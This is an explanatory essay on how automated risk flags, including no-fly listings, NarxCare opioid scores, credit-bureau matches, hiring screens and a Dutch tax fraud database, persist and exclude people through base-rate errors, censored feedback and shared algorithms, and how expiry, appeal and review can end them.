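# Sticky risk flags in automated gatekeeping: how they last, and how expiry, appeal and human review can end them

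## What is a risk flag, and what makes one stick?

Governments, pharmacies, lenders and online platforms keep records that mark some people as risky, and use those records to decide whom to let onto a plane, treat, lend to or serve. In November 2004 an FBI agent filling in a watchlist form on Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, ticked the boxes the wrong way round, which put her on the US no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. Officials took her off the no-fly list almost at once, but the State Department revoked her student visa that same month, and nine years later she had still not been able to return to the US. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014)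 records these events and the government's concession that Ibrahim was never a threat.

The judge wrote that such information can spread through linked government databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away", and ordered the agencies to correct all their lists. The judge did not find that the wrong box had caused the visa trouble. The agent had meant to put Ibrahim on several other lists, including the one consular officers consult, so she might have lost the visa anyway.

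A risk flag is a mark or score attached to a person that makes a gatekeeper more likely to refuse, delay or restrict them. A gatekeeper is the person or system that controls access to things like medicine, travel, credit or an account. A flag is sticky if it keeps having effects after someone has refuted the evidence for it, or after that evidence has grown old or stopped predicting anything.

### Making, matching and acting

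Three steps can be automated: making the flag, matching it to a person, and acting on it. The main cases differ in which ones are automated.

In prescription monitoring, software makes the flag. US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, such as opioids and sedatives, and software called NarxCare turns the entries into scores. *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, published by its maker, Bamboo Health, describes two types. Narx Scores rank a patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against that of other patients in the state. The Overdose Risk Score, from 0 to 999, is calculated by logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that combines several factors, in this case ten, into one estimate. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use NarxCare. The company says the overdose score does not predict anyone's death and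 only measures how closely a patient's record resembles those of people who died. The score is still a risk flag because its effect on the gatekeeper is what matters.

That gatekeeper is a clinician, and Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) warns repeatedly that nobody should give or refuse medicine based on this information alone. In practice, a clinician may still cite the score as the reason for a refusal. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Elizabeth Amirault, who was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement in 2022 and recalled a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

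People decide whom to put on the no-fly list. An agent nominates someone on a form, computers copy the entry to the watchlists the form specifies and help match travellers against them, and the airline must turn away anyone who matches. The decision to list someone involves a forecast, though no algorithm makes it. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld listing criteria that require a prediction of future criminal conduct.

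Lenders report how their customers repay, a credit bureau compiles the reports into a record, and a formula turns the record into a score. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *The Tyranny of Data?*, described automated scores as already a standard input to the price of mortgages and car loans. The bureau also matches records to people, and it can match them wrongly, as happened to Sergio Ramirez. The bureau TransUnion sold an extra check against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom American companies may not do business. According to the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the check compared only first and last names. When Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer's credit check linked him to the list, and he and his wife bought the car in her name only, as the Federalist Society recounts in its summary of the case. The Treasury's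 entry may have been accurate, but TransUnion had attached it to the wrong person. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files.

Account bans on online platforms are the newest case, and there software can do all three jobs.

### Three kinds of wrong flag

Some flags, like Ramirez's, are wrong from the start because of bad data or mistaken identity. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes another probable case, that of Kathryn, a Michigan graduate student with endometriosis. A hospital stopped her opioids after a staff member pointed to the scores in her chart, and her gynaecologist then dropped her, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn had two sick dogs, and vets' prescriptions go under the owner's name, so she apparently looked like a patient collecting drugs from many doctors. The company behind NarxCare told WIRED that pets'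 prescriptions very rarely raise a score. A flag that was wrong from the start needs to be corrected at the source and in every copy held elsewhere. If a matching rule caused the error, as at TransUnion, correcting one person's file doesn't stop the next person with a matching name from being wrongly flagged.

Other flags were right once and are now out of date. Here a complaint about accuracy gets nowhere, since the record contains no error. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, point out that a record can describe someone accurately as they once were and mislead about who they are now. What helps is a limit in time. US credit-reporting law has one: background-check companies, which fall under the same statute as credit bureaus, may not report most adverse items more than seven years old. It can be surprisingly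 hard to say which items are old. Tracie Grijalva lost her nursing licence in 2011, and because of that the government barred her from federally funded health programmes, a bar that was still in force when the company ADP reported both facts in a background check. The Ninth Circuit (2025) held that ADP could report the bar, which was current, but that the old revocation fell foul of the statute. (ADP still won the case on other grounds.)

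A flag can also be accurate and recent but irrelevant to the decision at hand. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged as "doctor-shoppers", people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs, had cancer. Cancer patients often see many specialists, so an accurate count of their prescribers is very little evidence of misuse. Correcting the record can't help these patients, and waiting won't help while treatment continues, because each new prescription renews the pattern. They need a gatekeeper who looks at the context, or a rule that excludes the prescriber count from that decision. Fenwick and colleagues describe the same problem with criminal records, when a judgment about the risk of reoffending becomes a general view that a person is unreliable and affects credit or housing decisions to which the offence has little relevance.

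### False positives and the base rate

A system can flag the wrong person even when its data is accurate, recent and relevant, because prediction is imperfect and most of the events gatekeepers screen for are rare.

Suppose a gatekeeper screens 100,000 people, of whom 1%, or 1,000, really are what the flag says. That 1% is the base rate: how common the outcome is among everyone screened. The screen catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 800 of the 1,000 true cases, missing 200, and 4,950 of the remaining 99,000 people. Those 4,950 are false positives, people flagged as risky who are not. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really are what the flag says:

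precision = 800 / (800 + 4,950) ≈ 14%

So about six in seven flagged people are false positives, even though the screen is fairly good. A flagged person is about 14 times as likely to be a true case as someone picked at random. Precision is low because people who are not true cases far outnumber those who are. The same screen would have a precision of 64% at a base rate of 10%, and under 2% at a base rate of 0.1%.

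Real figures can be lower than the invented ones. In *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm*, Al Faysal, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which patients starting opioids would be diagnosed with opioid use disorder (addiction) within the next three months. Their validation sample of 60,694 patients included 323 cases, a base rate of 0.53%. The model's highest-risk group, roughly the top tenth, contained 6,696 people and 218 of the cases. The group therefore captured 68% of all cases, with a precision of 3.26%. Some of the other 6,478 people may have had an addiction that no doctor recorded, or developed one later, so the true precision is probably somewhat higher, though only a great many such cases would raise it much.

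Whether 3% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the 6,696. Al Faysal and colleagues argue that low precision may be acceptable when the response is supportive, such as closer follow-up or a review of the patient's medicines, and they contrast this with refusing to prescribe or stopping a drug abruptly. This seems right, and it means that a flag can become indefensible without changing, if a gatekeeper starts using it to refuse people when its makers meant it to prompt a conversation.

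Outsiders often can't find out the precision of a working system. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild NarxCare's overdose score from its published description and got precision between 0.01 and 0.32, while the maker reports 0.75. However, they had to predict outcomes other than the overdose deaths the maker used to train its model, and in one of their datasets only about 1% of patients had the outcome. The gap therefore doesn't prove the maker's figure wrong.

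### Why gatekeepers keep flags

Gatekeepers have good reasons to keep records of past behaviour, which often predicts future behaviour. A lender who ignored missed payments would make more bad loans and recover the losses from other customers. In medicine and aviation, missing a danger can kill people. Al Faysal and colleagues cite a figure of more than 82,000 opioid deaths in the United States in 2022. The watchlist system that caught Ibrahim grew out of the attacks of September 11, 2001, before which agencies had failed to connect what each of them knew. The judge who ruled for her treated it as undisputed that the government should track terrorists. Fenwick and colleagues want old records to lose force, but they still think it would be irresponsible to ignore all past conduct, and they accept that police, courts and victims have legitimate uses for records of it.

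In the worked example, each true case caught comes with about six false positives (4,950 divided by 800), so as a rough test, flagging is worth it if catching one true case does more good than six false flags do harm. Six extra bag searches are easy to justify if they stop one attacker, but it is much harder to justify leaving six patients in untreated pain to prevent one addiction. A flag also becomes harder to justify over time, because old evidence usually predicts less while the flag continues to harm the person who carries it.

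Gatekeepers may face more risk for wrongly approving someone than for wrongly refusing them. WIRED reports that doctors in most states must consult the prescription database or risk their licence, and that they can face prosecution for prescribing to patients whom the system rates as high-risk. A doctor who wrongly refuses a patient faces much less risk of such penalties.

### What makes a flag stick, and what can end it

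Much of the stickiness is inertia. Fenwick and colleagues observe that an available record tends to stay in use until someone shows why it should not, when the institution should have to explain why it still matters. People forget, or change their minds about someone they have got to know, but software keeps applying a flag unless its designers arrange for it to be removed or revised. The flagged person may also be unable to challenge it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that people on a watchlist get no formal notice and may learn they are on it only when an airline turns them away. Copying flags between databases makes these problems worse.

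Designers and lawmakers can build an ending into a flag. Expiry is a fixed date after which nobody may use the flag, like the seven-year limit in credit reporting. Decay is a rule by which a flag gradually loses weight if no new event occurs. Narx Scores have both features. According to a NarxCare help page, the calculation covers at most the past two years, and opioids dispensed last month add more to the score than the same quantity dispensed a year ago. The score falls for someone who stops taking controlled drugs, while a patient with a lasting illness keeps adding new events. However, a high but steady dose need not produce a high score, according to the Florida Department of Health's patient information page *About NarxCare*. Under review-or-lapse, a flag ends unless someone renews it, with reasons, by a set date. Fenwick and colleagues propose something close to this for risk classifications,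 and note that it is easier to impose on a model than on a human judge, because a judge cannot choose to forget.

The other remedies start with the flagged person. Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and seeking its reversal, as Ibrahim did in court. Recourse means changing one's own situation so that the next decision comes out differently, for instance by paying off a debt before applying again. Redress is the whole procedure for getting a record checked, corrected or removed. The company that produced the damaging score may send the person elsewhere for this. Bamboo Health, for example, refers patients who find wrong data to the state that runs the database. Human review gives a person the chance to check the machine's output, either before the gatekeeper acts on it or after someone complains. People turn to this safeguard most readily, though in Ibrahim's case a person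 caused the error by ticking the wrong boxes.

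## How does a single flag turn into lasting exclusion?

Someone who is refused misses out on a flight, a loan or a prescription. The refusal also changes what gatekeepers can later find out about that person, and sometimes what goes into the next score. One flag, even a mistaken one, can therefore keep someone out for years without anybody deciding that it should. Some of these mechanisms have been observed in real records, while others are known mostly from mathematical models and simulations.

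### Refused people produce no evidence

Suppose a gatekeeper represents one person's risk as a Beta(3,7) distribution. A Beta distribution describes an uncertain probability with two numbers that work like tallies, here three bad outcomes and seven good ones. The estimated risk is 3/10, or 30%, and this gatekeeper refuses anyone at 20% or more. Each trial without incident would add one to the tally of good outcomes. The person would need six such trials to be cleared, because five would lower the estimate only to 3/15, or 20%, while six would lower it to 3/16, or 18.75%. But the gatekeeper refuses the person, so none of these trials happens, and the estimate is still 30% ten years later.

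The refusal has a rationale. If people's true risks are spread as the gatekeeper assumes, only about 18% of those with this record would get through six trials without a bad outcome, and somebody would have to bear the consequences of the bad outcomes among the rest. But the gatekeeper can't learn who belongs to the 18%, or whether its assumption was right. This lack of evidence about refused people is called censored feedback, and because of it, wrong refusals are never discovered.

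Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) define the idea formally in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*. In their model, a lender works in rounds. In each round, it fits a formula to the loans whose outcomes it knows, uses the formula to approve or refuse new and returning applicants, and adds the approved loans to its data once it sees how they turned out. The lender censors a type of applicant if, from some round onwards, it would refuse that type under every formula it fits. Refusing them might be right, since they might have defaulted, but the lender has no way to check.

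They then simulated a lender with one group making up 15% of its applicants, and deleted from the starting data everyone in that group who had repaid. The simulation ran for twelve rounds, each with 100 new applicants and a newly fitted formula. In the main setup, the lender approved 0% of the group's applications, compared with 58.6% for a lender with representative starting data. Across all eight setups, the first lender approved at most 2.7% of the group's applications, while the second approved between 34% and 66%.

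The problem did not show up in the lender's own performance figures. One common measure, AUC, is the probability that a formula ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On its own records, the censoring lender scored 0.795, slightly better than the 0.779 of the lender with representative data. A manager comparing those scores would have picked the censoring lender, but on an unbiased sample of applicants it scored 0.671, against 0.777 for the other lender.

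Ordinary events can start lasting exclusion. In one of Chien and colleagues' examples, 70% of a group would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of the repayers as defaulters. Only 42% of the group then appear to repay, so a lender with a 50% cutoff refuses them all. In another example, the lender tightens its criteria for the first round only, but still refuses the group under every later formula. This second example seems especially relevant to sticky flags because gatekeepers do get stricter temporarily, after an attack or in a recession, and may keep refusing the same people once the reason has passed.

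In the main setup of the simulations, the group's approval rate rose to 41.6% when refused applicants learned which changes would get them approved and made those changes. Approving 1% of refused applicants at random raised it to 14.6%. This recourse had no effect when the required change was bigger than applicants could make.

Chien and colleagues deliberately built the trap into their simulation, so their results show that refitting the formula doesn't get a lender out of it, but not how many real lenders are in it. Real borrowers also have a way out that the simulated ones lacked. Someone refused by one lender can borrow from another and repay, and the first lender can see the repayment through the credit bureau. New evidence about a person stops completely only if every gatekeeper refuses them.

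### Refusals that make the record worse

A refusal can also feed directly into the next score. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops they found into five kinds, according to what the decision changes. In one kind, censored feedback, the decision changes the data that the gatekeeper uses to build its next formula.

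In a feature feedback loop, the decision changes what the gatekeeper can observe about a person, but not the person. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a credit score, which rises when a borrower repays and falls when they default. An applicant whom every lender refuses can't do either, so a careful person with no credit history continues to have none. Chien and colleagues cite research estimating that about 26 million Americans are in this position.

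In medicine, a doctor who drops a patient because of her score can make her record worse. She has to find another doctor, which adds a prescriber to her record, and having many prescribers looks like doctor-shopping. Something similar happens to jobseekers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) cite research in which longer unemployment lowers the chance of an interview, so each rejection makes the next one a little more likely.

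Sometimes the decision changes what the person does next, which Pagan and colleagues call an outcome feedback loop. A lender that considers a borrower risky may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. An auditor would have trouble catching this, because the records will show that people flagged as risky did default more often, but not how many would have repaid on ordinary terms. Refused people may also stop applying, and then they drop out of the records.

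These loops can also work in a person's favour. Repaying a first loan makes a second one easier to get, and Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can reduce bias as well as reinforce it. They based their classification on a reading of other papers and a simulation of news recommendations. This is good evidence that the loops are possible, but not of how strong they are in credit or medicine.

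### One flag, many gatekeepers

A wrong refusal does limited harm if the next gatekeeper decides differently. If ten gatekeepers each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless people, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given harmless person is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. About 40% of harmless people (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would still be refused at least once.

If all ten gatekeepers instead use one shared flag with the same error rate, 95% of harmless people are never refused, and all ten gatekeepers refuse the remaining 5%. Wrong refusals still average half a refusal per person, but they all fall on that 5%.

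When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), an influential paper by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, warns that it could exclude some people from a whole field of opportunities. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm from a book by Cathy O'Neil. One employer after another rejected Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

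People also make mistakes, but Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that human mistakes are more varied, so a résumé one employer dislikes may appeal to another. This is only partly true because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, hiring managers share prejudices, such as those against applicants with foreign accents, so their errors also fall on the same people.

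*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, measures how far errors coincide by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the systems were independent. If two independent gatekeepers each refuse 5% of people, 0.25% should be refused by both. If the gatekeepers share a flag, they refuse the same 5%, and the ratio is 20. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Toups and colleagues, found more shared failure than chance predicts among commercial and other deployed systems in several fields, and improvements to individual models mostly didn't reduce it. Hard cases explain some of this. In skin diagnosis, the models tended to fail together on cases that two dermatologists had both got wrong.

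The largest measurement so far comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of the employer's current staff to decide whether to recommend them. A "do not recommend" result has the same effect as a risk flag, although it doesn't accuse the applicant of anything. Applicants may play the games only once every 330 days, so the results of one session are reused when they apply to other employers during that time.

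Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. This comparison is rough because some positions are stricter than others, but the excess remained when the researchers accounted for those differences. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

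The exclusion wasn't total. When the researchers had 495 of the vendor's models assess 939 sampled applicants, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. In a simulation where applicants sought only jobs connected with those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications before the risk that all would be rejected fell below 0.1%. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

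It's less clear how much of this the shared vendor caused. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, and someone who suits none of ten jobs will be rejected for all ten even if the employers decide separately. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that experiment looked independent, but its designers had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to agree. The cause is certain only for the 42 models that served more than one employer, where the same score counted at each, and few applicants encountered those models.

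### Old suspicion and new

An earlier flag can reduce the evidence needed for the next one. In the previous section's worked example, a flag raised the probability that someone was a true case from 1% to 14%. Suppose the person then submits a form late, which is twice as common among true cases as among other people. The late form raises the probability from 14% to 24% for the flagged person, but only from 1% to 2% for someone without a flag. A gatekeeper that acts at 20% will therefore refuse the flagged person but not an unflagged person with the same late form. This reasoning is sound while the flag is still informative, but if someone has since refuted the flag, the correct probability is 2%.

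Copying a flag into other databases can make the problem worse. Each independent flag from that screen multiplies the odds by 16 (80% divided by 5%). A gatekeeper that finds the same flag in two databases and counts it as two independent findings will raise its estimate of the probability from 14% to 72% without any new evidence.

In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue that a gatekeeper mainly afraid of trusting the wrong person will tend to act on such weak signs, so that one missing signature on a welfare form becomes a "failure to cooperate". They also think such a gatekeeper is slow to notice its mistakes, because a system that finds a lot of fraud seems to work if officials already believe fraud is everywhere. This part of their paper is theory, illustrated with cases.

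The Dutch tax authority provides a documented case of suspicion spreading between offices. From November 2013 to February 2020, it ran a database of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). The country's privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted half a million signals, some dating from 2000, about at least 244,273 people in its report *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). A signal could be a record of proven fraud, an anonymous tip, a report from the police or a municipality, or the output of the tax authority's own fraud-detection algorithms.

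Staff labelled some people as fraudsters without a proper investigation. When an investigation found no fraud, they often didn't note that in FSV, and the suspicion stayed. In a fuller version of the report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that the departments for private taxpayers and smaller businesses did not, as a rule, enter the results of follow-up checks in the database. This differs from censored feedback because the tax authority had evidence that would have cleared people, but its staff didn't record it. They also didn't delete old signals, including those carried over from an earlier system that, according to DutchNews.nl (2021), went back to 2001.

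Meanwhile, officials could use FSV to assess tax returns and benefit claims, and the tax authority's criminal investigators and debt collectors consulted it. Some models for estimating fraud by businesses also drew on it, so a suspicion produced by one algorithm could become an input to another. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the regulator's penalty decision, adds that officials looked at FSV when deciding whether to penalise people who owed tax or had to repay benefits, and that the tax authority had shared FSV data with other public bodies and private parties. By then FSV held more than 540,000 signals on more than 270,000 people, hundreds of them children.

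Most of these people did not know they were in FSV, even when the tax authority questioned them because of a signal. By the time of the penalty decision, about 200,000 had received a letter, and about half of those had learned why they were listed. In some cases, the tax authority itself no longer knew the reason.

The regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million, including €750,000 for incorrect and outdated information and €250,000 for keeping it too long, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*. The minister accepted the findings. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a separate affair, although some of the parents caught up in it were also on this list (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The regulator recognised that the tax authority has to fight fraud, and some of the people in FSV had committed it. Its investigation established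 where the flags went and that they could lead to closer scrutiny and financial harm, but research into how people had actually fared was still under way when it imposed the fine.

### When a shared flag is better

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If employers have a fixed number of vacancies, sharing an algorithm changes which applicants end up without a job, but not how many. They extend this argument to college places and, roughly, to lending, because lenders have limited money. They accept that the argument fails where everyone above a fixed pass mark gets in. Most risk flags seem closer to that case, since the government, for example, can take one traveller off the no-fly list without adding another.

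The argument for sharing flags is stronger when gatekeepers screen for danger. Suppose that ten gatekeepers each catch 80% of dangerous people, independently, and that a dangerous person needs to get past only one of them. Then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of dangerous people get past at least one. If all ten rely on one shared flag that catches 80%, only 20% do. Sharing stops a flagged dangerous person from getting through by trying another gatekeeper, though it also shuts out a wrongly flagged harmless person everywhere. This argument is strong for airlines and for opioids, which a person can seek from several doctors. It's weak for loans, because a lender that misjudges a borrower mostly loses its own money.

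A shared flag can also be more accurate than separate ones if it pools every gatekeeper's evidence. Hedden and Raghavan simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates whose quality they could only estimate. The employers' hires were worst when they all relied on a single estimate, better when they used separate estimates, and best when they all used the average of the separate estimates. If pooling evidence cut the error rate in the earlier example from 5% to 1%, the ten gatekeepers would make a fifth as many wrong refusals, and 99% of harmless people would never be refused. But all ten would refuse the other 1%, which gatekeepers judging separately would almost never do. Whether that's an improvement depends on how much worse it is to be refused everywhere than to be refused occasionally.

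Gatekeepers won't necessarily find the better arrangement by themselves. Hedden and Raghavan summarise a model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) in which two employers each do better by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own. Yet the people they hire can be worse on average than if neither had switched. Later work suggests the loss is usually modest.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously combines copying with censored feedback. In their model, people choose one after another between two options, and each picks the one with the better results so far. If they all see the same results, an unlucky start can put everyone off the better option permanently. Separate groups that don't share information each get their own chance to discover which option is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, sharing makes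 the accumulated evidence more likely to favor the wrong option. A little randomness or variety in people's choices can prevent this. The proof assumes that any number of people can pick the same option, which fits pharmacies and online platforms better than jobs.

They also suggest that faults may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many. For a risk flag, that advantage depends on gatekeepers checking the central record each time. Staff at the Dutch tax authority exported signals from FSV to Excel files, which a correction in the database would not have changed.

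## What do prescription-monitoring scores do to patients?

NarxCare, the software that scores patients' use of controlled drugs, draws on state databases called prescription drug monitoring programmes. Bamboo Health runs these databases for more than 40 states and territories, about twice as many as use NarxCare. Some of the higher counts of states using NarxCare may come from confusing the software with the databases. Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* that clinicians in over 45 states see the scores, displayed prominently in the medical record, for example next to a patient's height, weight and allergies.

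### From prescriptions to a number

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) explains the calculation behind the three Narx Scores. For opioids, the software counts the patient's prescribers and pharmacies, adds up the doses, and counts the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. It does this for the past two months, six months, year and two years. It then converts each figure into a rank from 0 to 99 among the patients in the state's database, and averages the ranks over the four periods.

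In the manual's example, a patient has average ranks of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. Doses make up half the weight:

(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software puts a 2 at the end, making the score 632. In Bamboo Health's example state, about 78% of patients scored 200 or less and about 1% scored 600 or more.

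Very different histories can produce the same score. Bamboo Health describes a man with back pain who has seen 17 prescribers in a year and scores 671. It points out that he may attend a clinic with many staff, or depend on urgent care because he has no regular doctor.

Bamboo Health fitted the Overdose Risk Score to more than 5,000 accidental overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, and to 500,000 patients who took controlled drugs in the same period and didn't die of an overdose. A history of medication for opioid addiction has the most weight of the score's ten inputs, at about 30%. High-risk prescriptions in the past year count for 19%, being male for 16% and the number of pharmacies for 10%. Getting treatment for addiction therefore raises a patient's score, and buprenorphine, a common treatment, counts under both of the top two inputs.

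The weight for being male is puzzling because Bamboo Health matched the two groups by age and sex, which should have removed any difference in risk between men and women from the data.

### How long a high score lasts

Older prescriptions count for less in a Narx Score because they drop out of the shorter periods first. Suppose a patient gets prescriptions from six prescribers in one week and then none. Under the manual's sample table, the prescriber part of the score starts at 54 out of 99, falls to about 33 after two months, 18 after six months and 8 after a year, and reaches zero after two years. The flag therefore ends for someone who needed a lot of medicine only once, such as after an accident.

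Patients who need large amounts of opioids for years score higher than most patients for as long as their treatment lasts, even if they follow the guidelines. Bamboo Health designed the scores so that such a patient, with one prescriber and one pharmacy, falls between 200 and 500.

A patient's score will rise after her doctor drops her, though not by much the first time. If she goes from one prescriber and one pharmacy to two of each within two months, and the prescriptions overlap by six days, her score rises by about 55 points according to the sample tables. She would have to make several such moves in quick succession to go from a low score to a high one.

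NarxCare can also display warnings that are either on or off. According to Bamboo Health, the standard warnings in 2023 included one for more than five prescribers in any 365-day period and one for more than four pharmacies in any 90-day period. States could set their own thresholds instead. These warnings don't weaken over time. Since any 90-day period counts, a patient who used too many pharmacies in one such period can presumably keep the pharmacy warning until that period drops out of the two years of data.

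Most inputs to the Overdose Risk Score cover only the past year, but age and sex always count. Bamboo Health gives the example of a 56-year-old man who has had one testosterone prescription in the past year and scores 320 because of his age and sex. About 90% of patients score below 400, so his score isn't especially high, but he can do nothing to lower it.

### How accurate the scores are

The best-known test of the Narx Scores was at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. Researchers used the scores to classify 1,523 people picking up opioids as low, moderate or high risk, according to Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022). They compared the results with the ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire in which people report their own substance use. The company concluded that the scores work as a first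 screen, which clinicians can use to decide when to look more closely.

Buonora and colleagues are less impressed by the same study, which Cochran and colleagues published in 2021. It found a false positive rate of 17%, a false negative rate of 13% and a kappa of 0.35. Kappa measures how far two tests agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Buonora and colleagues call 0.35 poor to fair. People with worse pain and people who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work were the most likely to score too high.

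Some of those false positives may have been flagged correctly, because people understate their drug use on questionnaires. But the study included only people collecting an opioid prescription, so it left out patients whom a doctor had already refused. It also didn't test whether people with high scores go on to overdose.

The Overdose Risk Score is supposed to indicate a patient's risk of dying of an overdose. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 77% in the data it used to build the formula and 73% in a later check. In the first dataset, only about 1% of people had died of an overdose, and even among those who scored 800 or more, the figure was 33% (42 of 127). The reported precision therefore can't mean that about three in four patients with a high score will die of an overdose, though a doctor could easily read it that way.

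The explanation seems to lie in the mix of people behind the percentages. Bamboo Health also reports that the score flagged 71% of those who died and wrongly flagged 21% of those who didn't. These figures give a precision of 77% only if half of the people tested had died:

precision = (0.71 × 50) / (0.71 × 50 + 0.21 × 50) ≈ 77%

If one in 100 had died, the same score would have a precision of about 3%:

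precision = (0.71 × 1) / (0.71 × 1 + 0.21 × 99) ≈ 3%

Among real patients it is probably lower still, because even the 1% reflects how many survivors Bamboo Health chose to include.

This arithmetic may also explain why Wang and colleagues got such low precision when they tried to rebuild the score. The outcome occurred in about 1% of patients in one of their datasets and about 11% in the other. At those rates, the company's own figures for hits and false alarms imply a precision of 3% and 30%, respectively. Wang and colleagues got between 1% and 32%. They suspected undisclosed inputs, undocumented data processing, or a flaw in how the company had assembled its cases, but none of these may be needed to explain the result. The comparison is loose, because in the California data they had to predict who would receive addiction medication, which is the most heavily weighted input to the real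 score.

A more worrying result is in the company's later check, which used about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients from a second state. The manual lists how many people in each range of scores had died, and those counts give the following shares:

| Overdose Risk Score | Had died, first state (2013–2016) | Had died, second state (2017–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–199 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 200–299 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
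| 300–399 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 400–499 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 500 and over | 12.4% | 1.7% |

In the first state, people who scored 500 or more were about 40 times as likely to have died as those who scored in the 200s. In the second state, they were hardly more likely to have died. Bamboo Health cautions that few people in the second dataset had high scores, and only about 30 of the deaths were in the top range, so the true difference could be larger. The company also reports that the score flagged 75% of those who died and cleared 73% of the survivors. This seems inconsistent with its own counts, in which a cutoff of 300 flags 75% of those who died but clears only 36% of the survivors.

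The drug supply may be part of the reason. Buonora and colleagues note that heroin, illicit fentanyl and mixtures of drugs drove the later waves of the overdose epidemic, and pharmacies don't report those. If so, the formula relies on an outdated pattern, even when a patient's score is up to date.

Epic, a health-record software company, has a separate opioid score with a different weakness. It uses a patient's health record to estimate whether they will overdose or be diagnosed with opioid addiction in the next year. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports the first outside evaluation, which covered 704,764 patients at 92 primary care clinics. More than 2,000 of the patients overdosed or were diagnosed, and the score had flagged 185 of them, or around 8%.

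Most of the patients it flagged had neither. Epic's designers had accepted so many false alarms that doctors should expect only about one in ten flagged patients to have a bad outcome. That is still some 30 times the rate among all the patients in the study, so a flag is informative. The lack of a flag is little reassurance, because most of the patients who came to harm weren't flagged.

### What happens to patients

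Much of the evidence about refusals is testimony, like Elizabeth Amirault's account of the nurse practitioner who cited her Narx Score. Beverly Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a volunteer group for pain patients, said in Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) that providers keep turning patients away and that the problem is getting worse. She told KFF Health News that some patients who lose their prescriptions turn to illegal sources. These accounts credibly describe what can happen, but they don't show how often it does, because patients whose scores caused no trouble have little reason to contact such a group.

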